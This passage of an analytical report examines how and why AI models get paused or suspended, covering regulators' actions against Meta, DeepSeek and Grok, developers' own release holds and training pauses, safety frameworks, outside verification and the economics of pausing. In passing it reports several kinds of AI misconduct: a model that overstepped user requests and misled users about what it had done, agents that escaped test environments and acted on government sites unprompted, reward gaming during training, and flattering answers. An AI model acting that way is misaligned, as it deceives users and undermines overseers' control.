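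Nobody lost a service, because Meta's assistant had not yet launched in the EU. But the pause in training on European posts lasted more than eleven months, far longer than Italy's ban, and had no written condition for restarting. The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion in September 2024 and received it in December. Meta therefore spent about half the pause waiting for regulators to agree on how the law applied to training.

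Meta then revised its proposal, and the DPC made further recommendations. The company gave people longer notice and a simpler in-app objection form. It also added filters on the models' output and steps to remove identifying details from the data, and it updated its risk assessments. The DPC required a report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards worked. It did not announce a fine.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

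The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025 and soon had about 50,000 daily users there. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission began a preliminary inspection and recommended that the company suspend the service while it fixed any problems. DeepSeek accepted, and the app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores at 6pm on Saturday 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

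Anyone who already had the app could keep using it during the pause, and everyone could still reach the chatbot through its website, although headlines made the pause sound like a ban. The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* quotes the PIPC as saying that a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined". The regulator instead advised existing users not to type personal information into the app. That advice is odd if the danger was serious, since DeepSeek was already collecting those users' data. The pause kept the number of people affected from growing but did much less for those already affected.

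The inspection found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts and device details, without their consent, to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience, but the PIPC considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary. DeepSeek blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, almost eight weeks into the suspension. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the regulator's estimate that DeepSeek may have improperly sent the information of about 1.5 million users abroad.

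The PIPC adopted its findings on 23 April and recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred and publish a privacy policy in Korean. By then the company had added age checks and fixed several security flaws, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

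Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes Korean Privacy Policy... App Downloads Yet to Resume* reports that, according to a PIPC official, DeepSeek could decide for itself when to resume downloads if it accepted and carried out the recommendations. On 28 April DeepSeek published a Korean policy that let users refuse to have their data sent abroad, and downloads resumed at about the same time. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says that DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations only in part.

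The PIPC seems to have been pleased with the result. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the regulator presented it in a competition for good public administration.

### Grok's pictures of real people

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI owns, found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Many posted the results publicly, often under the victim's own picture.

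X first limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool and made them easier to identify, but did not change the tool. British ministers complained that X had turned an unlawful capability into a premium service. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X.

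In mid-January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, after X promised them further safeguards. The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January, after X had announced the new limits.

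Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok themselves, and X had to satisfy them to restore access. Elsewhere, X limited one feature while officials were still investigating or threatening action, so those limits count as a self-suspension, though one made under heavy pressure. People outside the blocked countries could still use Grok as a chatbot throughout. The limit on editing images of real people was meant to last, so it had no restart condition.

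### Why these pauses stayed local

A privacy regulator protects people in its own territory, and a company can block access from one country far more easily than it can sort its users by nationality, which the June 2026 order required Anthropic to do.

Location checks don't block everyone. Koreans whose app store accounts were registered abroad, for example, could still download DeepSeek's app. Such gaps matter less for protecting privacy than for keeping out attackers. If a pause protects nine out of ten people's data, it achieves most of what a privacy regulator wants.

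The problems were also mostly outside the model. OpenAI could add an age question for Italy, and DeepSeek could stop sending prompts to Volcano, while the same model kept running everywhere else. X could refuse one kind of picture without changing the rest of Grok. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, by contrast, worked the same way in every country, so fixing it for only one would have been pointless.

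DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, and anyone in South Korea could have run a downloaded copy during the suspension. Access to such copies would usually undermine a pause, but it didn't here because a copy on someone's own computer doesn't send their prompts to DeepSeek or Volcano.

Training data is much harder to confine to one country. Once a model has learned from Italians' posts, OpenAI cannot remove what the model learned only for users in Italy. The Garante did not ask it to, and settled for notices and a right to object. The DPC intervened before Meta started training, when leaving out Europeans' posts was still easy. This is a good argument for reviewing training plans early, even though the DPC's review took so long.

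### Whether pausing early earned lighter treatment

The Garante's fine is the most direct evidence, because the authority explained how it weighed two suspensions by OpenAI. When the leak came to light in March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline itself and repaired the fault. This quick response was one reason the Garante considered the failure to report the leak minor. The authority also noted that the leak might have affected only 440 Italian users and that OpenAI had reported it, though to the wrong authority.

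The Garante gave OpenAI no credit for the suspension that followed its order. A short duration can reduce a fine, but the Garante refused to consider that OpenAI's wider violations had lasted only four months, because they had ended only when it intervened. It did give OpenAI credit for the new notices and age checks. The court annulled the decision for unrelated reasons, so this reasoning is not binding, but it suggests that a regulator treats a company that stops voluntarily differently from one that stops under orders.

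DeepSeek's treatment in Italy and South Korea fits the same pattern. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began 2025 by restricting the processing of Italian users' data by the two companies behind DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. A few weeks later DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, where it kept its existing users and could choose when to return.

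IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that the PIPC fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about $1.4 million) in 2024 for passing customers' details to foreign sellers without telling them. DeepSeek received only recommendations for a similar fault, though it had been in the country for just a month. Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, reports that the regulator might have opened a formal investigation if DeepSeek had rejected its terms.

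Comparing Meta with OpenAI gives a less encouraging answer. Meta told its regulator about its plans, paused when asked and made the changes the DPC wanted. OpenAI trained on Europeans' data first. It obeyed the Italian ban at once but contested the fine, although it could have settled for half the amount by paying within 60 days. Neither company paid a fine in the end. OpenAI lost one national market for four weeks, while Meta, which had consulted its regulator first, waited more than eleven months to begin training on European posts. The difference lends some support to Fratta's complaint in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had already used Europeans' data.

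The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regulators. Meta wanted to use years of posts from two of the world's largest social networks, and the DPC had good reason to settle the legal questions before Meta began. OpenAI also won in court because its European base was recognised while the Italian case was under way. Meta's European base had long been in Dublin, so it could not have used that argument. If Meta had refused to pause, the DPC could have banned the processing.

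## Pauses that developers began themselves

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. The full model generated unusually fluent text for its time, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing messages. No official had asked for the delay. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

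GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so OpenAI could not have recalled a version after releasing it. Releasing it in stages gave the company a few months to watch how people used each version before it published the next. But other people could build similar models. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published one about as large as the full GPT-2, having trained it with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing.

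Dario Amodei, who led the research team that built GPT-2, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches, later faced a similar choice at Anthropic. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in the summer of 2022 he held back the first Claude chatbot for more safety testing, partly because he did not want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had done the right thing, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

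### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and Google, had access, according to FoxxeLabs' *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Challenge Anthropic's Gated Approach*. Anthropic set the limit itself, but officials soon helped decide who could have access, which led to the dispute over the about 50 organisations that Anthropic had added.

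The hold began before the public heard of the model. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. The hold ended when the company released Fable 5, a later model of the same class, with unusually strict classifiers. Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted. In practice, the hold therefore lasted until Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough for a public release. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

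Google gave a similar reason for withholding Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, the company released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers. Early testers had already used it to find a flaw in software that hospitals worldwide rely on. Google also volunteered early access to the US government. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) identifies the channel for governments and trusted partners as Google's Fairwind Program.

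Schenck (2026) explains in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google planned to collect testers' feedback and widen access once it was convinced that Argon was robust enough. The hold lasted 13 days, the same as OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had commercial reasons to keep the hold short. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that the company was trying to catch up with its rivals after months of delays and had cancelled its previous flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Vetted defenders still get a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, so Google now has two tiers of access, similar to Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos.

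OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. The concern was the model's own behavior rather than hackers. The model failed the company's tests because it carried on with tasks beyond what the user had asked, sometimes without permission, and misled users about what it had done, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

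GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a cancellation than a pause. OpenAI set no condition for restarting it, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to reuse the underlying base model for later GPT-6 models.

Anthropic's latest hold has no end date. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's disclosure on 30 November that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard Anthropic thought more capable models required. He did not say which models or how many. Customers kept the models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened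 monitoring. Amodei mentioned no government request, and Anthropic will decide when the classifiers are good enough.

Of these four holds, only Argon's clearly coincided with an offer of government access, and Google still chose the release date. However, every developer that held back a model after June knew what had happened to Fable 5.

### Withdrawals after release

Developers have also withdrawn products that people were already using, and the best-known cases concern bad answers rather than dangerous abilities. In February 2024, Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. Without any government requiring it, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and left the rest of the chatbot running. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore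 the feature within a couple of weeks. Google restored it six months later with a newer image model, first for paying subscribers.

In April 2025, OpenAI chose to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it made the model flatter users and endorse plainly bad ideas. The company began restoring the previous version within three days. It later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened its controls on flattery. Some of its expert testers had sensed that something was off, but it had launched the update because the measurements looked good. Users lost little because OpenAI had an older version ready. OpenAI never brought the faulty update back, so it didn't need to set conditions for doing so.

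A politician did play a part when Google removed Gemma, a family of open-weight models, from its AI Studio website in the autumn of 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma had generated a false allegation of sexual assault against her, and told Google to shut it down until the company could control it. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and had never meant consumers to use it for factual questions. This comes close to a suspension at the government's request, although one senator does not speak for the government. The suspension was also very partial, because developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API and anyone could run a downloaded copy.

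### Why a training pause doesn't suspend access

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Stopping either stage delays a future model but doesn't affect released ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two pauses of this kind in the second half of 2026.

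| Training pause | What stopped | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Safer research systems and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments, for several weeks | A classifier to block escape attempts, and manual review of some environments |
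| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | Confidence that it had "additional safeguards" |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Early signs that Astra might reach the top grade for hacking ability added to the urgency.

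The company also introduced a rule for much shorter pauses. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself.

The *Los Angeles Times* article "OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites" reports that the second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

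Anthropic's summer pause also followed break-ins by its models during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, its riskier reinforcement learning and, briefly, its own hacking tests. Most of this work had resumed by the
post's date, 31 August. The post also describes two earlier interventions. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in over 10% of them, and reinstated those only after repairs.

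No incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), and its smaller-scale research continues (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

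None of these pauses cut off customers' access to a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing its first pause. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the time it disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues that halting that launch would have made no sense unless there were new problems, because the model had probably finished training some time before.

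Anthropic's training delay and its release hold of 30 November are separate decisions. The delay postpones pretraining by six weeks, while the hold has no stated length. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two, but some press reports treat them as one decision. CyberScoop's article, for example, describes a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model. A customer who relied on that article might expect the held models in January. If Anthropic keeps to its plan, it will begin pretraining a different model that month, and the held models could come out earlier or later.

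### What the companies' frameworks promise

Since 2023, the largest developers have published frameworks describing the dangerous abilities that should stop them from training or releasing a model. Their promises to stop have since become weaker or more conditional.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities, and not to release a model that was too risky until adequate safeguards were in place. Under a 2024 version, Anthropic would also withdraw a model already in use if it could not contain the model's risks, and substitute a less capable one. The 2023 version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly, and the 2024 version allowed them if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

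The company has since changed its commitments more than once. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protections, although it had originally promised to define the fourth level fully before doing so. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced that system.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models that cross danger thresholds. Anthropic now promises to implement safeguards, publish evaluations and explain how it is handling risks, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. The new policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic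 believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. For a "Critical" model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The original 2023 framework had no such exception. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again to cover training more fully.

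Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, provided for pausing deployment or development if a model neared a danger threshold before protections were ready. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced what it called a more consistent procedure for deployment protections. It requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which a company governance body must approve before general release. The 2025 version also warned that Google's adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. This caveat is less specific than OpenAI's exception and therefore easier to invoke.

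Exceptions for rivals can trigger one another. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second may relax its rules in response, and a third may then cite both to justify doing the same. Defenders of flexible policies reply that AI changes quickly, and that a rigid promise can commit a company to measures that no longer help. Critics worry that vagueness makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to persuade itself that a launch is safe.

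So far, developers' written commitments have been a poor guide to their behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, but later that year it held models back and delayed training. OpenAI's summer pause fits its Critical clause better, because Astra seemed to be approaching the Critical level at the time, but OpenAI also attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in. Public incidents and the companies' own tests seem to have mattered more than the written thresholds.

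### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its pretraining delay. Only Anthropic's documents record the original November date, and only Anthropic will know when training starts. The company could have postponed a run that would have been late anyway. Suspending a released model is easier to verify because anyone with an account can check whether it has stopped answering, as Willison did with a script in June.

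The blog concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October filing to go public. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay, but the disclosure doesn't show how much of the time went into safety work.

The same problem is subtler with launch holds. Outsiders could see that Argon was unavailable, but not whether Google would otherwise have been ready to sell it. A company looks better if it attributes a delay to safety than to a shortage of computing power or an unfinished feature.

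Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies, with access like an employee's. In September he proposed that they verify safety practices, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. By the end of November, Anthropic had brought in people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and from SecureBio and Accenture.

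Such an evaluator could check most of what Tech Trenches says nobody can check. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computing power for weeks, so an evaluator with access to the computing clusters' schedules and records could see whether a run had started. An evaluator who arrived before the company changed its plan could also compare the original with the new one. It would be harder to judge why the plan changed, or whether six weeks was enough.

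Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research may continue during that time. This would be harder to verify than a full shutdown because the same experiment can serve both purposes. An evaluator would have to examine individual projects rather than check whether the machines were running. Anthropic has not said that anyone will do this.

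Access also helps the public only if evaluators can report what they find. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its conclusions about how quickly the company's models were improving. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Redactions may protect trade secrets, but they leave readers relying on METR's judgement. For a pause, an evaluator could still be useful by publishing only the planned date, the actual date and whether the company met its own restart condition.

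Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wants more than voluntary checks at individual companies. He called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A company that invites evaluators can also restrict what they see or end the arrangement. Amodei now proposes legally requiring embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to remove them when it most wanted to resume.

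## What a developer gains and loses by pausing

A developer that pauses a model without an order gives up revenue now to avoid a larger loss that may never happen. This is true whether it acts on its own initiative or agrees to an official's request, because either way it could keep the model running.

### A simple decision rule

For the developer, a pause pays when:

*cost of the pause* < (*fall in the chance of an order* × *cost of an order*) + *fall in expected harm and liability*

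A pause costs the developer the daily loss times the number of days paused, plus the lasting loss from customers who never come back. An order costs the developer money in the same two ways. The last term covers the damage people might do with the model if it stayed available, and whatever the developer might have to pay for that damage.

The daily loss is usually smaller than the model's daily sales because some customers switch to the developer's other models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) lists Fable 5's tier at $50 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), twice the price of Opus. Customers who moved the same work to Opus in June therefore still paid Anthropic about half as much as before, while those who moved it to OpenAI paid Anthropic nothing and might have stayed there.

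A developer saves little by serving fewer requests. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Most of the lost revenue is therefore lost profit, unless the developer has other work ready for the idle computers.

In this invented example, a developer loses $20 million for each day that its best model is unavailable. That is a plausible loss from one model among several, since The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, or about $129 million a day. If the developer pauses voluntarily, it needs 7 days to fix the fault and loses another $20 million from customers who leave for good, for a total of $160 million. If officials order a suspension, it lasts 19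 days, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. More customers leave because nobody can tell them when the model will return, so the lasting loss is $120 million and the total is $500 million. Pausing also avoids $20 million in expected harm and liability.

The developer then has to recover the other $140 million of the pause's cost by making an order less likely. Since $140 million is 28% of $500 million, the pause saves money only if it cuts the chance of an order by more than 28 percentage points.

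This condition is hard to meet. If the initial chance of an order is only 20%, the pause loses money even if it removes the threat completely. A three-day pause with the same lasting loss would cost $80 million and would need to lower the chance of an order by only 12 percentage points to break even. The longer pause would be worth its cost even without any threat from the government if it avoided more than $160 million of harm.

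The harm is the hardest part to estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that losses from a catastrophic AI incident would exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The developer would have to pay for much of the damage itself, but it cannot pay more than it owns. If it counts only its own liability, it will leave out part of the harm to others, and some pauses that would benefit the public will not seem worthwhile to it.

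### When a pause looks like an admission

Pausing could make an order more likely, although the rule assumes it makes one less likely. A developer that withdraws its model tells officials that it has found something worrying. An undecided official may treat this as evidence and impose conditions on the model's return. The table continues the invented example and assumes a 40% chance of an order if the developer does nothing.

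| Chance of an order after the pause | Expected saving on orders | Harm avoided | Cost of the pause | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $175 million | $20 million | $160 million | Gain of $35 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $20 million | $160 million | Loss of $40 million |
| 50% | −$50 million | $20 million | $160 million | Loss of $190 million |

In the last row, the pause would pay for itself only if it prevented more than $210 million of harm. A developer with that much harm to prevent should pause anyway, but one with only a possible fault has a financial reason to keep quiet about it.

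Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its safety positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The warning concerns those positions in general, not pauses in particular.

Pausing is most dangerous when officials don't yet know about the fault, because the pause can reveal it. By 12 June Amazon had already described the jailbreak to Bessent, so a pause would have revealed very little. A developer that finds a fault through its own tests would reveal more by pausing.

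Officials can also learn from a pause that asking works. If agreeing once leads to a second request for another seven days, the developer in the example pays $320 million, and the first pause has to cut the chance of an order by 60 percentage points to break even. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted a similar repeat in June, telling Fortune (2026) that Anthropic and the administration would make up within 48 hours and "then in six weeks it'll happen again". The dispute took far longer than 48 hours to settle, and no second order followed.

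### Voluntary action under threat

Economists have studied a similar choice in pollution control, where companies sometimes cut emissions before any law requires it. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator and a polluter who can reach a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. An agreement can be cheaper for both sides because it leaves the polluter free to choose its methods and reduces administrative costs. The polluter should accept any agreement that costs it less than the chance that the law passes multiplied by what the law would cost it. Officials will therefore get only a weak agreement if the threat of legislation is weak.

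Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, ask when companies can prevent regulation altogether. In the first stage of their three-stage model, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which costs them time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. In the third, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules apply.

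Companies can prevent regulation by voluntarily cutting pollution until what remains no longer justifies the cost to consumers of campaigning against it. This only works when organising a campaign is moderately expensive. If it is very expensive, consumers would never have campaigned, so the companies have no reason to cut anything. If it is very cheap, the companies would have to cut so much to prevent a campaign that they may prefer to risk regulation.

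In June 2026 officials could act very easily, since one letter was enough. The model suggests that a developer would have to offer a lot to prevent such a letter, but much less to prevent a new law, which takes Congress months or years to pass. But a pause would have given officials what they had asked for, at least temporarily.

The model also assumes that companies cannot reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because they have built cleaner equipment. But a developer can end a pause whenever it likes. Lasting changes, such as Anthropic's new classifier or its promise to give officials early access, should therefore do more to prevent an order than a pause alone.

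Maxwell and colleagues tested how the threat of regulation affected releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the US government did not regulate at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The economists compared states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, and found that states with proportionally more members had lower releases. Their statistical method allowed for the possibility that heavy pollution itself makes people join such groups. In 1987 the federal government also began requiring companies to publicly disclose their releases, and the economists cautiously suggest that this strengthened the threat in most states.

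Research has found that the public can gain when companies prevent regulation by making voluntary cuts. Under certain assumptions about lobbying, these cuts increase the total reduction that consumers would get if they campaigned for regulation. If consumers still choose not to campaign, they must be better off not doing so. But this argument requires consumers to see what the companies have done, which they usually can't when a developer pauses training.

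A developer also has more to gain from pausing when a threat targets it alone than when the threat covers the whole industry. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) describes the free-rider problem that arises when regulators threaten every firm unless the industry as a whole meets a target, since each firm would like the others to do the work. Lutnick's letter named two of Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would have had most of the benefit of preventing the letter. If a pause by Anthropic helps to prevent a law that covers every frontier developer, OpenAI and Google also benefit, without losing sales.

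### What share prices show about recalls

Companies in other industries have withdrawn far more products than AI developers have, and researchers have measured how investors reacted. They usually run an event study, which calculates the "abnormal return" by taking the change in a company's share price over the few days around an announcement and subtracting the change they would have expected from the market as a whole. If investors reward caution, abnormal returns should be higher after a voluntary recall than after one forced by a regulator.

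In short-term studies, investors often don't reward companies for recalling products voluntarily. *Corporate Motivations of Product Recall Strategy* (2014) starts from earlier evidence that voluntary recalls do not lead to better abnormal returns than involuntary ones, although companies mean them as a good sign. It attributes this to managers' mixed motives. An investor who hears about a voluntary recall cannot tell whether the company is being careful or has found something worse than it admits, and this uncertainty can cancel out the credit for acting early. In China, though, share prices have reacted worse to passive recalls than to proactive ones.

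The results look better over a longer period. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, examined 280 car industry recalls between 2005 and 2015. They measured short-term abnormal returns and also used calendar-time portfolios, which track the combined monthly return on a hypothetical holding of shares in all companies that have recently had a recall. According to *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary by MSI, the research institute that published the paper, starting a recall voluntarily, putting effort into the remedy and showing commitment to the brand were best for long-term value.

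These findings are compatible if investors first react to the bad news and only later learn how well the company handled it. But well-run companies may be more likely both to recall products early and to do well afterwards, in which case the later success would reflect good management in general rather than the early recall. Cars are also an imperfect comparison, because an owner can usually keep driving until the repair, while a customer of a suspended model loses access immediately and can switch to a rival the same day. For AI developers, the car study is mainly a reason not to judge a pause by the share price that week.

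### Rivals and coordinated pausing

A developer loses more by pausing when competitors keep going. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. By that estimate, six weeks equals between about a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

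In 2023, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that developers should pause together. The scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
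4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, while the others take similar precautions where they need to.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The pause would also cover released models. Participating developers would restrict access to any that resembled the failed one, so they could not release frontier models with open weights.

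A pause would cost a developer much less if its rivals paused too. Suppose half of the invented $20 million daily loss is business that goes to rivals. A joint pause would cut the daily loss to $10 million, and the lasting loss may disappear because customers have nowhere better to go. If it does, a seven-day pause costs $70 million instead of $160 million, and is financially worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an order by more than 10 percentage points.

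Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, developers publish their test results and pause under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with each other. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests everyone's models and tells all of them to pause when one fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually face legal requirements, but regard the shared auditor as close to the best compromise between what would be useful and what companies might accept. Even then, they expect developers to hesitate, because a pause could cost them billions of dollars.

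A company could also abuse the scheme. The leading developer might report a false danger to hold back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, which would make lying risky but would do less to stop a company from sincerely interpreting a borderline result in its own favour.

A joint pause is legally difficult because competitors would be agreeing not to sell something. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are normally per se illegal, and a joint pause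 could look like one.

Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, safety might not count as one. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

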